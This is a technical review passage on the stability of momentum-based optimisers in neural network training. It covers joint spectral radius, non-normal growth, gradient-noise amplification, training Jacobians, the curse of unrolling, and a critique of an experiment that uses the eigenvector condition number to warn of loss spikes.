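A second test is whether a single energy function falls under every matrix in the set. For one matrix with spectral radius below one, some quadratic function of the state always falls at every step, and *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026) relies on such a function for heavy ball. For a changing matrix, Lee proves that a shared energy function exists whenever the joint spectral radius of a finite set is below one. The construction adds up the squared lengths of the worst possible future states, weighted so that the sum stays finite. Conversely,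 if every matrix multiplies the length of any state by at most γ, measured in the same norm, the joint spectral radius is at most γ.

The function also works for weighted averages of the matrices. The momentum block depends linearly on ηλ, so along a single direction, a function that works for the smallest and largest curvatures also works for every curvature in between.

It is also possible to bound the growth by comparing eigenvectors from one step to the next. Write each matrix as VₜΛₜVₜ₋¹, with its eigenvectors in Vₜ. If all the eigenvalues have absolute value √β, each new matrix in the product contributes a factor of at most

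√β · ‖Vₜ⁻¹Vₜ₋₁‖

*Provable Acceleration of Heavy Ball beyond Quadratics* calls the corresponding quantity the instantaneous rate. When the matrix stays the same, the mismatch ‖Vₜ⁻¹Vₜ₋₁‖ is one, leaving only the decay in the bound. In the alternating example, the mismatch is 1.112, which gives a bound of 1.055 per step, close to the actual 1.054. The decisive quantity is therefore how far the eigenvectors move between steps, which the condition number of either matrix does not measure.

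*Provable Acceleration of Heavy Ball beyond Quadratics* (2022) used this bound to argue that momentum keeps its speed on a class of non-quadratic losses. *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that an erratum later added a restrictive condition on the Hessians, and that other researchers found an incorrect inequality in the remaining argument for one dimension. The single-step bound is elementary algebra and does not depend on the claim about momentum.

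Neither the joint spectral radius nor a shared energy function is easy to find for a large network. The joint spectral radius also measures growth under the worst possible sequence of matrices, which training may never produce.

### When the curvature depends on position

On a fixed loss, the curvature can't vary freely because it depends on the parameters. Even so, Liu and colleagues constructed cycles in which its variation keeps a run from converging. The gradient at a displacement x from the minimum equals H̄x, where H̄ is the average Hessian along the line to the minimum. Each step therefore multiplies the error by an update matrix whose curvatures lie within the loss's overall range.

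*Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2014) shows that if the loss is quadratic, the largest spectral radius over that range gives the worst-case rate. Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč (2026), in *Two Answers on Heavy-Ball Dynamics*, proved that this can fail for other strongly convex losses, where the curvature may vary between its two bounds. With the settings that are fastest on quadratics, heavy ball converges on every such loss if and only if the curvature ratio R is below 9 + 4√5, or about 17.9, which corresponds to a momentum of only 0.38. Above that threshold, some runs from rest grow exponentially on some losses, and the worst growth factor approaches 1.71 per step as R increases.

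More cautious settings restore convergence but lose most of the speed. Hernanz proved that, for large R, the best guaranteed rate for heavy ball with constant settings is about 1 − 8/R per step, compared with 1 − 2/R for plain gradient descent and 1 − 2/√R for heavy ball on quadratics. At R = 10,000, reducing the error by a factor of e takes about 50 steps on quadratics with the fastest settings, about 1,360 in the worst case with Hernanz's settings, and 5,000 with gradient descent. Hernanz's settings keep momentum high but use a step size about √R/8 times smaller than the fastest settings do.

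The limit comes from losses on which the parameters spiral in slowly. In Hernanz's example, R is 100, β is 0.736 and the largest ηλ is 2.5. The error eventually shrinks by at least 14% per step on every quadratic in the class, but by only 8% on the constructed loss, where the parameters also turn by a seventh of a circle each step. The gradient there always points at the same non-zero angle to the displacement, which a quadratic cannot maintain because its Hessian is symmetric.

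To show that the settings achieve the rate, Hernanz uses a shared energy function made up of the loss, a kinetic term and two small corrections involving the gradient. This energy falls by the required factor at every step for every loss in the class.

The slowdown can occur without rotating eigenvectors. *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D* (2026) proves that heavy ball also fails to accelerate on losses of a single variable, where the Hessian is a number and has no direction to rotate. All these results concern the worst loss in a class, so they show that lasting growth is possible, but not that ordinary networks produce the sequence of curvatures it requires. If the Hessian varies continuously near the minimum, a run that gets close enough converges at the same rate as on a quadratic loss.

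### Resonance from the order of the data

Periodic drift in the input distribution can also make the curvature periodic, as in linear regression, where the curvature depends on the inputs. Banman, Peet-Pare and colleagues (2022), in *Resonance in Weight Space*, studied momentum when the input distribution drifts, as it can in reinforcement learning or when data arrive in a stream.

The test computes the matrix that carries the state through one period and predicts divergence if its spectral radius exceeds one. It applies to a continuous-time approximation of momentum. On a regression problem with two weights and a sinusoidal drift, the predicted regions of divergence matched the experiments closely. An irregular drift concentrated around the same frequency gave very similar regions, so the drift did not have to repeat exactly to cause divergence. Lower momentum removed the divergence, and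 noisier gradients weakened the resonance.

The effect was much milder in settings that matched the theory less closely. On a randomly switching regression problem where momentum had ended up around 10¹⁹ from the solution, Adam did not diverge, although it converged worse at some switching intervals. A small neural network trained with momentum did not diverge either, but its test loss was highest when the data switched every 5 to 40 steps. All the data were synthetic. Shuffling the examples would break up most such switching patterns, so a random sequence of matrices is more relevant to ordinary training.

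### Random batches

Bollapragada, Chen and Ward (2022), in *On the fast convergence of minibatch heavy ball momentum*, analysed changing update matrices for least-squares problems with an exact solution. Each batch gives a random update matrix whose average is the full-batch matrix T. They asked how large the batches must be for momentum to converge as fast as it does with the full batch.

If the matrices were symmetric, one could bound their product by the product of their norms. For momentum, this fails even without randomness. The error after k steps depends on ‖Tᵏ‖, which decays, but the upper bound ‖T‖ᵏ does not, because ‖T‖ is at least one: the first column of each block is (1 + β − ηλ, 1), which has length at least one. Gelfand's formula, by which ‖Tᵏ‖^(1/k) approaches the spectral radius, solves the problem for a fixed matrix but does not apply to a product of different matrices.

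Bollapragada and colleagues therefore change to the eigenvector coordinates of T. There the average matrix is diagonal, with norm √β, and only the random deviations from it remain. A theorem on products of independent random matrices then applies. If each factor has an average of norm at most q and a root-mean-square deviation of at most σq, the expected norm of a product of k factors is at most

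qᵏ · exp(√(2v · max(2v, log k))), where v = kσ²

Small deviations therefore barely affect the decay. However, the change of coordinates can magnify the deviations by a factor of κ(V). The variance of a batch average is inversely proportional to the batch size, so the batch size that the proof requires grows with κ(V)². At the settings that are fastest on quadratics, κ(V) is infinite, so the proof has to use slightly different settings.

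The result is that momentum keeps a rate of 1 − 1/√R, in expectation, with batches of order

d · log d · R̄ · √R

where d is the number of parameters and R̄ is the average curvature divided by the smallest. For d = 1,000, R = 10,000 and R̄ = 100, this expression is about 69 million, before an unspecified constant. The requirement does not depend on the size of the dataset, so it can in principle be much smaller than the full batch. It is also only a sufficient condition. Bollapragada and colleagues report that a concurrent analysis, with extra assumptions about the data, needs batches smaller by a factor of R.

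At the other extreme, they cite a proof by Jain and colleagues that momentum with a batch size of one sometimes converges no faster than gradient descent with the same batch size. Large batches keep the update matrices close enough to their average for its eigenvalues to determine the speed of convergence, but single examples do not. Neither theorem gives the batch size at which momentum loses its advantage. The batch-size-one result also doesn't show that momentum diverges, only that it can lose its speed-up.

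### Gradient noise

Even if every batch had the same curvature, its gradient would differ from the full gradient by a random error. Each error is a small perturbation, which the dynamics amplify and then damp while new ones keep arriving. Along one direction, momentum becomes

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)xₜ − βxₜ₋₁ + wₜ

where the errors wₜ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Let hₖ be the effect of a unit error k steps after it first moves the parameters. Independent contributions add in variance, so the parameters settle into random motion around the minimum with variance σ²(h₀² + h₁² + h₂² + …).

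In a one-variable system that multiplies its state by ρ at every step, hₖ = ρᵏ and the sum is 1/(1 − ρ²). With ρ² = 0.9, the variance is 10σ². Momentum with β = 0.9 at the upper merging value, ηλ ≈ 3.797, has the same spectral radius but

hₖ = (k + 1)(−√β)ᵏ

Each error therefore grows 7.4-fold over 18 steps before it starts to shrink. The sum of the squares is (1 + β)/(1 − β)³, so the variance is 1,900σ², 190 times as large. The typical distance from the minimum is about 44σ instead of 3.2σ.

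The variance at any stable curvature follows from two averages. Let v be the steady variance and c the average product of successive positions. Multiplying the recursion by xₜ and averaging gives c = (1 + β − ηλ)v − βc. Squaring the recursion and averaging gives a second equation for v and c, and eliminating c leaves

v = σ²(1 + β) / [ηλ(1 − β)(2(1 + β) − ηλ)]

Mohammadi, Razaviyayn and Jovanović (2019), in *Robustness of accelerated first-order algorithms for strongly convex optimization problems*, derive the same formula from a matrix equation for the steady covariance. At ηλ = 1.9 the formula gives only 5.3σ², although the spectral radius is still 0.949. At the lower merging value, 0.0026, it gives 1,900σ² again, even though an error that starts from rest never grows there. This happens because a random error also changes the velocity, and a sudden velocity along a nearly flat direction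 causes growth. The effect on the loss is about 1,440 times smaller than at the upper value, because the curvature is that much lower.

Comparing 1,900 with 10 isolates the effect of non-normality, but it overstates how much choosing momentum increases the variance. At the curvature ratio for which β = 0.9 is fastest, about 1,440, errors decay very slowly under plain gradient descent even at its fastest step size, and noise accumulates to a variance of 361σ² along the extreme directions. Momentum's variance is then 5.3 times as large for the same σ. Its step size is also 1.9 times as large, which magnifies each gradient error, so the variance ratio rises to 19 when the gradients are equally noisy. But momentum needs about 37 times fewer steps to reduce an initial error.

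Mohammadi, Razaviyayn and Jovanović (2022), in *Tradeoffs between convergence rate and noise amplification for momentum-based accelerated optimization algorithms*, proved that some such trade-off is unavoidable. They measure speed by the settling time, 1/(1 − ρ). For a fixed noise level σ and any stable constant settings, the settling time multiplied by the worst variance grows at least as fast as R². Their upper bound on the variance grows with the cube of the settling time, and heavy ball attains this bound at its fastest settings, whereas in a normal system the variance grows only linearly with the settling time. Slowing the method down can make the effect of gradient noise arbitrarily small, but it does not help in the same way against errors added directly to the parameters, such as rounding errors.

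How Nesterov's method compares with gradient descent also depends on what is measured. Mohammadi and colleagues found that, when the largest curvature is fixed and the smallest approaches zero, Nesterov's method spreads the parameters more widely than gradient descent but has a smaller average excess loss, because the extra spread is along flat directions. The heavy-ball method increases both the spread and the average excess loss relative to gradient descent.

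The variance formula also shows how much the curvature can vary randomly before momentum no longer has a finite steady variance. Suppose ηλ varies independently from step to step, with variance s². The averaging argument still works, but the right-hand side of the squared equation gains a term equal to s² times the steady variance. A finite solution exists only if s² is less than σ²/v, where v is the steady variance for constant curvature. At ηλ ≈ 3.797 and β = 0.9, the limit on s² is 1/1,900, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6% of the average curvature. At ηλ = 1.9, the standard deviation can be up to about 23% of the average.

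If the curvature varies between single examples with a standard deviation equal to its mean, the variance along this one direction stays finite only when batches contain more than 19 examples at ηλ = 1.9, or more than about 27,400 at ηλ = 3.797. With smaller batches, the mean squared error grows without bound, but most runs can still converge because rare runs with very large errors can dominate the average.

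## Calculation and measurement: how a whole training run responds to small changes

If a network is small enough, one can compute the product of all the update matrices along an entire run. Training turns the starting parameters θ₀ into the trained parameters θ_T, and the derivative of θ_T with respect to θ₀ is a matrix called the training Jacobian. For plain gradient descent, the chain rule gives

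∂θ_T/∂θ₀ = J_T J_{T−1} … J₁

With momentum, the product acts on parameters and velocity together. The training Jacobian is then the block of the product that maps a change in the starting parameters, with the velocity left at zero, to a change in the final parameters.

### Singular values

A matrix turns a small ball of starting points into an ellipsoid. The right singular vectors are the perpendicular directions in the ball that become the ellipsoid's axes, and the left singular vectors are the directions of those axes. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches the right singular vectors, and the largest of them is the matrix's norm.

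If every left singular vector matches its right partner up to sign, the matrix only stretches or flips along perpendicular directions, so it is symmetric and therefore normal. A real normal matrix can also rotate, but only among directions that it stretches equally. So if the singular values are all different and the left and right vectors do not match up to sign, the matrix is not normal. The sixth power of the earlier example A is an extreme case, because it stretches one direction 27-fold and the cosine between the left and right singular vectors for that direction is 0.03.

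### A network of 4,810 parameters

In *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) computed the whole matrix for a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. They trained the network on small images of handwritten digits for 25 epochs (passes through the data), using momentum and random batches, until the training loss was close to zero.

About 3,000 of the 4,810 singular values were extremely close to one. Their left and right singular vectors were nearly identical, so a perturbation along any of these directions came out of training almost unchanged. About 750 singular values were below one. About 500 were above one, some by orders of magnitude, and the cosine between their left and right vectors exceeded 0.6.

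A cosine of 0.6 is high, since two random directions in 4,810 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, but it still corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. The training Jacobian is therefore not normal, unless the singular values in this group come in equal sets. The individual update matrices could still be normal, because the product of two symmetric matrices is symmetric only if they commute. Plain gradient descent on a loss with changing curvature would usually have a non-normal training Jacobian too.

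Belrose and Scherlis attribute the amplified directions to non-convexity, arguing that gradient descent with a stable step size cannot amplify anything on a convex loss. This is true of plain gradient descent while every curvature stays between 0 and 2/η. But their run used momentum, which with β = 0.9 can amplify a perturbation 14-fold from rest, even on a convex quadratic.

That growth would normally die out before the end of a long run on a fixed quadratic, but it might persist on a real network. If the curvature drops to nearly zero while a perturbation is enlarged, little is left to shrink it again. Curvature does drop this way under the usual classification loss once a network fits its training data almost perfectly. Random batches could also be a cause, since changing update matrices can sustain growth that each one alone would not. Negative curvature, temporary growth under momentum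 and switching between batches can all leave singular values above one in the product, and the product alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. Repeating the measurement with plain full-batch gradient descent would narrow down the cause, because growth would then require a curvature below 0 or above 2/η at some step.

Belrose and Scherlis also tested how far the linear approximation holds by perturbing the starting parameters along a singular vector and retraining. Along a typical direction, with singular value near one, the response matched the prediction for every perturbation size from 0.001 to 1,000, but along the most amplified direction the approximation failed somewhere between 0.1 and 1. For perturbations larger than 1 along that direction, most of the response was in directions where the linear approximation gives no change.

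Moving the trained parameters along the amplified directions changed the network's predictions on test images, while moving them along the unchanged directions had almost no effect, except on unusual inputs such as white noise.

In a second experiment, on a 61,706-parameter image network trained with Adam, most singular values were again very close to one. The matrix had 3.8 billion entries, and computing the singular values alone took hundreds of CPU-days. Belrose and Scherlis did not obtain the singular vectors, so the cosine is unknown at this size.

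### Paired runs in larger networks

For larger networks, researchers train two copies that differ by a small perturbation and measure how far apart they end up. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) gave both copies the same batches and removed all other randomness. With a standard image network on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start sent the copies to different solutions, with higher loss on the straight line between them. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only a perturbation one-tenth the size of the initial weights still separated the solutions.

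The direction of the perturbation hardly mattered at the start. Later, the networks tolerated random perturbations better than perturbations along a batch gradient, as one would expect if only a few directions are amplified.

Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between copies did not grow exponentially, and concluded that linearised dynamics do not describe it. A fixed update matrix with an eigenvalue outside the unit circle would eventually produce exponential growth, but a product of changing matrices need not grow at a steady rate, so this finding alone doesn't rule out linear dynamics. They also found stronger evidence against linear dynamics, which is that the distance curves were nearly indistinguishable for perturbations of different sizes. Under linear dynamics, a perturbation that starts ten times smaller stays ten times smaller, so the linear phase must have ended early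 in these runs.

The same thing happens in language models. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 77-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. At ten checkpoints they changed either the weights or one of Adam's two running averages by about one part in 100,000, then continued training the changed and unchanged copies on identical batches.

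| | Perturbed at step 2,000 | Perturbed at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the copies' updates after 200 steps, relative to the update's size | 0.96 | 0.039 |
| Difference between their weights after 1,000 steps, relative to the weights' size | 0.39–0.40 | below 0.015 |
| Share of most likely next words that differ after 1,000 steps | about 27% | 1–1.5% |

Starting at step 2,000, the relative difference in the weights grew about 40,000-fold, but the average loss on new text differed by at most 0.06, on a loss of around 4. A network can therefore greatly amplify a perturbation to its weights with hardly any effect on the loss. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that many predictions are near-ties, which a small change can flip with little effect on the average loss.

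These results do not show that the growth was non-normal. The experiment did not measure eigenvalues. The copies were still far apart after 2,000 steps, so the growth was not temporary over that period. Tenfold changes in the size of the weight perturbation made little difference to the final separation, so the figure of 40,000 is not the norm of a product of update matrices.

Liu and colleagues derived the update matrix for AdamW's full state, including the squared-gradient average's response, which the frozen approximation leaves out. Perturbing either running average separated the copies about as much as perturbing the weights did. After 200 steps, the mean difference in updates was 0.51 for the weights, 0.51 for the gradient average and 0.53 for the squared-gradient average. An analysis of the weights alone would miss the separation caused by perturbing either average.

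The sensitivity score uses this matrix. It measures changes in the weights, the update and the preconditioner, each relative to its own size, which avoids adding quantities in different units. A version in raw units came out negative, which would indicate shrinkage, though it also used a different normalisation. The main score follows one random perturbation for up to three repeated steps on a single batch, rescales it after each step and uses only the last response. It therefore measures local sensitivity, not cumulative growth along the run.

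The score also predicted the final difference in updates less well than the learning rate did, with a correlation of 0.64 across the ten checkpoints, compared with 0.98. In a test across three training runs, adding the score to simpler measurements gave no consistent improvement. When Liu and colleagues used the score to decide when to damp training, the share of differing predictions after a perturbation at step 2,000 fell from 35.7% to 0.83%. The same amount of damping, timed by gradient size instead, reduced it to 0.76%.

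A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters was less sensitive. After 1,000 further steps, an average of 2.3% of its most likely next words differed. It had started from an already trained checkpoint, so its lower sensitivity may not be due to size.

### Differentiating with respect to a hyperparameter

Non-normal growth is certain in a related calculation, which is used to tune hyperparameters. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before a run, such as the step size or the strength of a penalty on large weights. Tuning it by gradient descent requires the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to it. Unrolling computes this derivative by differentiating through every step of the optimiser.

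Take plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss. Along one eigenvector, the error after k steps is eₖ = μᵏe₀, where μ = 1 − ηλ. Let a prime mark the derivative with respect to the hyperparameter, and suppose that the hyperparameter changes μ. Then

eₖ′ = μᵏe₀′ + kμᵏ⁻¹μ′e₀

Because e is the distance from the minimum, eₖ′ is the gap between the derivative that unrolling has computed so far and the correct one. The error and its derivative evolve together:

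```
| eₖ₊₁  |     | μ    0 |   | eₖ  |
| eₖ₊₁′ |  =  | μ′   μ | · | eₖ′ |
```

This is the defective matrix D from earlier with its coordinates swapped, and with μ and μ′ in place of λ and c. With many parameters, it becomes block-triangular with the update matrix J in both diagonal blocks, so each eigenvalue of J appears twice. If the spectral radius ρ of J is below one, the derivative converges too. But its error contains a term proportional to kρᵏ⁻¹, the factor that made the powers of D rise before they decayed. At ρ = 0.9, this factor peaks at 3.87. This happens even though J is symmetric and the run itself gets closer to the minimum at every step.

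### The initial rise and the step size

Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, worked out how large the rise can be on quadratic losses. Their simplest case is one in which the gradient at the starting point does not depend on the hyperparameter, as when a penalty pulls the parameters towards that point. Then μ′e₀ equals ηλe₀′, and the formula becomes

eₖ′ = μᵏ⁻¹ · (1 + (k − 1)ηλ) · e₀′

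Along a flat direction, ηλ is small, so the second factor grows slowly and the decay of μᵏ⁻¹ always outweighs it. Along a steep direction with ηλ close to 2, μ is close to −1, and the second factor grows by almost 2 per step. The rise therefore comes from directions where the optimiser overshoots the minimum at every step.

Fast training therefore conflicts with accurate derivatives. For a curvature ratio of 100, training is fastest with a step size of 2/(λ_max + λ_min), where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest curvatures. The distance from the minimum then shrinks by 2% per step, but the derivative's error can rise to 37 times its starting value, at around step 50. With a step size of 1/λ_max, the derivative's error never exceeds its starting value, but the long-run decay is only 1% per step. Scieur and colleagues prove that their worst-case bound falls at every step if the step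 size is below √2/λ_max, about 71% of the stability limit. At the fastest step size, the peak error and the time to reach it both grow in proportion to the curvature ratio.

Momentum makes the peak come earlier. The Chebyshev method, which varies its step size and momentum to get the best worst-case speed on quadratics, has a bound with k² in place of k. For a curvature ratio of 100, the bound peaks at 53 times the starting error at step 10. Heavy ball with constant settings can be worse, because its own update matrix can be defective. Starting from rest, at β = 0.9 and the upper merging curvature, the derivative of the error with respect to ηλ grows like k³ before it decays, reaching about 3,200 times the starting error around step 56.

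Scieur and colleagues saw the initial rise in ridge regression (least squares with a penalty) on two real datasets and a synthetic one, and also in logistic regression, which is not quadratic. They designed a method that keeps the derivative's mean squared error, averaged over a family of problems, below twice its initial value. In its late steps, the method reduces to a weighted average of heavy-ball positions. They caution that the method may not work well on problems that aren't quadratic.

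### Leaving out the early steps

Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extended the analysis to other losses, provided that each update brings any two parameter vectors closer by a factor of at least ρ. The derivative's error has a simple source in their proof. Unrolling evaluates the update matrix at the current parameters instead of at the solution, and the resulting mistake is at most proportional to the current distance from the solution. The mistake made at step i is therefore proportional to ρⁱ, and the remaining k − i − 1 steps shrink it by a further ρᵏ⁻ⁱ⁻¹. Every step contributes the same amount, ρᵏ⁻¹, and there are k of them:

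derivative error ≤ ρᵏ · initial derivative error + kρᵏ⁻¹ · Γ · initial distance

The constant Γ depends on how quickly the update rule's derivatives change with position. Mehmood and colleagues point out that this is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that a rise occurs. The contraction assumption also generally excludes heavy ball.

The largest errors come from the early steps, so one remedy is to run the optimiser for a while before differentiating. Skipping the first T steps multiplies the troublesome term by ρᵀ. It also saves computation, which can be used for more training steps. If differentiating a step takes three times as much computation as running it, the computation needed to run and differentiate 500 steps is also enough to run 800 and differentiate the last 400. Starting from the solution to a similar problem also helps, because it reduces the initial distance.

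Mehmood and colleagues tested this on random least-squares problems with 2 to 40 unknowns, keeping the total computation equal and taking the median of 100 repetitions. At the fastest step size, the largest problems did best with the most skipping tested, which cut the number of derivative steps by 80%. With 40 unknowns, ρ was 0.9997, so the factor kρᵏ⁻¹ would peak near step 3,600, but the version without skipping stopped after 1,000 steps, while the factor was still rising. Problems that converged faster needed less skipping. At a step size of one-third of 1/λ_max, skipping did not help because the derivative's error barely rose.

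Overshooting also matters when the hyperparameters and the parameters change together. Ariq and Wiest study leader–follower pairs. Here the hyperparameters are the leader, and the optimiser is the follower, which tracks the moving optimum. If the leader's error shrinks uniformly and the follower never overshoots, the growth is at most one plus the sensitivity of the optimum to the leader, however slowly both converge. In their experiments with a sensitivity of 3, a slightly sharper form of this bound was 3.30. Growth reached 4.2 when the follower took one gradient step at its fastest step size, which overshoots, and 4.5 when it used the Chebyshev method.

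Even an exact derivative is useless for tuning a neural network if it changes too quickly with the hyperparameter. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) therefore introduces metasmoothness, a measure of whether the outcome of training varies smoothly enough for gradient-based tuning. Measuring it takes three training runs and does not require computing the derivative.

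## Experiment: the eigenvector condition number as a warning signal in a small network

Ghosh's experiment appears to be the only published test of whether a non-normal update matrix gives warning of loss spikes. Ghosh reports that the eigenvector condition number, κ(V), differs about tenfold between the unstable and stable parts of a training run, while the spectral radius is the same in both. Ghosh presents the link between growth in the linearised dynamics and real loss spikes as a conjecture that the experiments support but do not prove.

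### The network and the runs

The network has 241 parameters, with ten inputs, one output and a hidden layer of 20 ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It learns a linear function from 500 random examples with slightly noisy labels. The network is small enough that the full Hessian is easy to compute, and Ghosh did so at every fifth step of the 600-step training, along with κ(V) and the spectral radius. The main run used momentum with β = 0.9 and η = 0.18, and a second run used Adam with η = 0.1.

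Ghosh counts a step as a spike if the loss is more than 15% above its lowest value in the previous ten steps. In the main run, the loss repeatedly climbed from near zero to between 2 and 12 before settling below 0.01. When Ghosh repeated the run with β = 0.95, the loss reached about 50.

| | β = 0.9, unstable phase | β = 0.9, stable phase | β = 0.95, unstable phase | β = 0.95, stable phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
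| Steps | 15–95 | 100–600 | 10–169 | from 170 |
| Spikes | 9 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| κ(V) | 50–500, some peaks above 1,000 | 10–30, isolated peaks | 50–1,000 | 15–30 |
| Spectral radius | 1.00–1.04 | 1.00–1.04 | up to 1.28 | 1.00–1.01 |

Sharpness gave an earlier warning than κ(V). With β = 0.9, sharpness crossed Ghosh's threshold of 11.1 at about step 10, 23 to 85 steps before the individual spikes. κ(V) gave no warning of the spikes at steps 33 and 48, but gave 10 to 45 steps' warning of those between steps 60 and 95. Ghosh accepts that sharpness was the better early warning and recommends κ(V) as a continuous measure of how severe the instability is.

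The lead times are weaker evidence than they seem. The whole range for sharpness, 23 to 85 steps, comes from a single crossing at step 10, followed by spikes at steps 33 and 95. The range for κ(V) likewise fits a single crossing at step 50, after two spikes had already happened. The lead times are also measured as if the first spike came at step 33, but Ghosh elsewhere puts it at step 15. If so, the shortest warning from sharpness was five steps.

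The separation between the phases has a similar weakness. Each run has one early unstable phase and one late stable phase, so any quantity that declines during training, including the loss, would separate them.

Ghosh also trained the network from five random starts, with 100 steps at η = 0.01 before switching to 0.18. The spectral radius again stayed between 1.00 and 1.04. These runs had no sharp spikes, so Ghosh could not use them to test whether κ(V) separates spiking from calm training. κ(V) stayed between 30 and 100, which Ghosh describes as consistent with the stable baseline. But the baseline in the main run was 10 to 30, and values of 50 or more came from the unstable phase, so a warning threshold of 50 could have produced false alarms in these calm runs.

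### Why the spectral radius stayed at one

No reported spectral radius was below one in either phase of any run. The experiment therefore does not show temporary growth in a system whose eigenvalues all guarantee decay, which is the case Ghosh's theory is about.

The reason lies in directions with little or no curvature. O'Neill and Wright (2017), in *Behavior of Accelerated Gradient Methods Near Critical Points of Nonconvex Functions*, work out the momentum eigenvalues for each sign of the curvature. Setting λ = 0 in the quadratic equation for μ gives

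μ² − (1 + β)μ + β = (μ − 1)(μ − β) = 0

so a flat direction has the eigenvalues 1 and β. A shift along it never decays because no gradient pulls the parameters back. If λ is negative, the left-hand side of the original equation equals ηλ at μ = 1, which is below zero, so one eigenvalue must be greater than one. Only positive curvature below the stability limit gives two eigenvalues smaller than one in absolute value.

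A ReLU network always has flat directions at a minimum, because multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number does not change the network's output. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) shows that every continuous symmetry of this kind gives a Hessian eigenvalue of exactly zero wherever the gradient is zero. Ghosh's network has 20 hidden units, so it has at least 20 such eigenvalues at any minimum where no unit's weights are all zero.

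During training the gradient is not zero, and these directions can curve. Let a be a unit's outgoing weight and w the vector of its incoming weights and bias. From Kühn and Rosenow's identity, the curvature along the unit's rescaling direction is

−2a · (∂L/∂a) / (‖w‖² + a²)

This is negative whenever a plain gradient step would shrink the outgoing weight. The same identity shows that the Hessian does not couple the rescaling directions of different units, so each unit whose outgoing weight would shrink adds at least one negative eigenvalue. The spectral radius can be below one only if a gradient step would enlarge all 20 outgoing weights, which is unlikely.

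Networks also have many nearly flat directions. Without ReLU, the output of Ghosh's network would depend on only 11 combinations of its 241 parameters, ten slopes and an offset. Kühn and Rosenow find that ReLU disturbs this structure only weakly, so most directions that would be flat in the linear network have only a small curvature. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, notes that the mass of near-zero eigenvalues persists when there are far more examples than parameters, so a shortage of data is not the cause.

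Small negative eigenvalues usually remain after training as well. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) found them after the loss had stopped improving, and they were orders of magnitude smaller in absolute value than the largest positive ones. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) found that their sum was proportional to the training loss in a small network trained on 500 images of digits.

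A small negative curvature is enough to produce Ghosh's readings. With β = 0.9 and η = 0.18, a curvature of −0.03 gives a spectral radius of 1.04, compared with 1.005 under plain gradient descent. The spectral radius is a maximum over all directions, so flat and slightly negative directions keep it at or just above one regardless of what happens along the steep ones. Its failure to separate the phases at β = 0.9 is therefore not evidence for or against non-normality.

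At β = 0.95 the spectral radius did separate them. Ghosh considers its peak of 1.28 a much weaker signal than a tenfold change in κ(V), but the two numbers are on different scales. A perturbation that grows by 1% per step is about 10% larger after ten steps, while one that grows by 28% per step is almost 12 times as large. If the 1.28 came from the steepest direction, the sharpness was about 22.07, just under 2% above the stability limit of 21.67 for momentum with these settings, and ordinary instability is enough to explain the growth at that point.

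### The stability threshold

Ghosh gives the sharpness limit for momentum as 2/((1 + β)η) and its value as 11.1. With β = 0.9 and η = 0.18, that formula gives 5.85, and 11.1 is 2/η, the limit for plain gradient descent. The correct limit for momentum is 2(1 + β)/η, which is 21.1 here.

Ghosh says the step size was about 1.7 times too large for stability. By the mistaken printed formula, that implies a sharpness of about 9.9, which is less than half the true limit. So the settings alone did not make the run unstable. The sharpness would first have had to more than double during training, which it may well have done, since Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness tends to rise to the limit.

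The lead times for sharpness depend on the same mistake. Once sharpness passes 11.1, the first step from rest can overshoot to a higher loss, but the dynamics stay stable until sharpness reaches 21.1. A fair comparison with κ(V) would use the crossing of 21.1, if there was one, and the lead times for sharpness would be shorter.

### κ(V) as a function of sharpness

For momentum, κ(V) comes from the 2 × 2 blocks, each of which depends only on η, β and one curvature. With η and β fixed, κ(V) therefore gives no information beyond the Hessian's eigenvalues.

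The table gives the values for Ghosh's settings. As in the paper, the state consists of position and velocity. The values are for a quadratic loss, taken one direction at a time.

| Curvature | Share of the limit | Larger eigenvalue, absolute value | κ(V) | Largest loss from rest, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 0.949 | 6.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.949 | 11 | 1 |
| 15 | 71% | 0.949 | 18 | 2.9 |
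| 20 | 95% | 0.949 | 48 | 13 |
| 21 | 99.5% | 0.949 | 165 | 75 |
| 21.11 | 100% | 1.00 | 425 | approaches 361 |
| 21.32 | 101% | 1.17 | 109 | unlimited |
| 23.22 | 110% | 1.77 | 37 | unlimited |

κ(V) becomes infinite at a curvature of 21.097, where the block's eigenvectors merge, less than 0.1% below the stability limit. If the steepest direction determines κ(V) and stays below that point, values of 50 to 500 correspond to a sharpness between 20.1 and 21.1, and the later values of 10 to 30 correspond to one between 9.5 and 18.5. The tenfold separation would then just mean that the sharpness was close to momentum's limit during the spikes and lower afterwards.

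That would be ordinary behaviour for this optimiser. In their paper on adaptive optimisers, Cohen and colleagues observed that heavy-ball momentum quickly moves to flatter regions when the sharpness passes the limit, whereas under plain gradient descent the sharpness hovers just above it. They suggest that this is because heavy ball's oscillations grow much faster past the limit. When the sharpness is 1% above it, they grow by 17% per step, compared with 2% for gradient descent. A linear target and a shallow network would also make the sharpness less likely to climb back, since Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening on easy tasks and in shallow networks.

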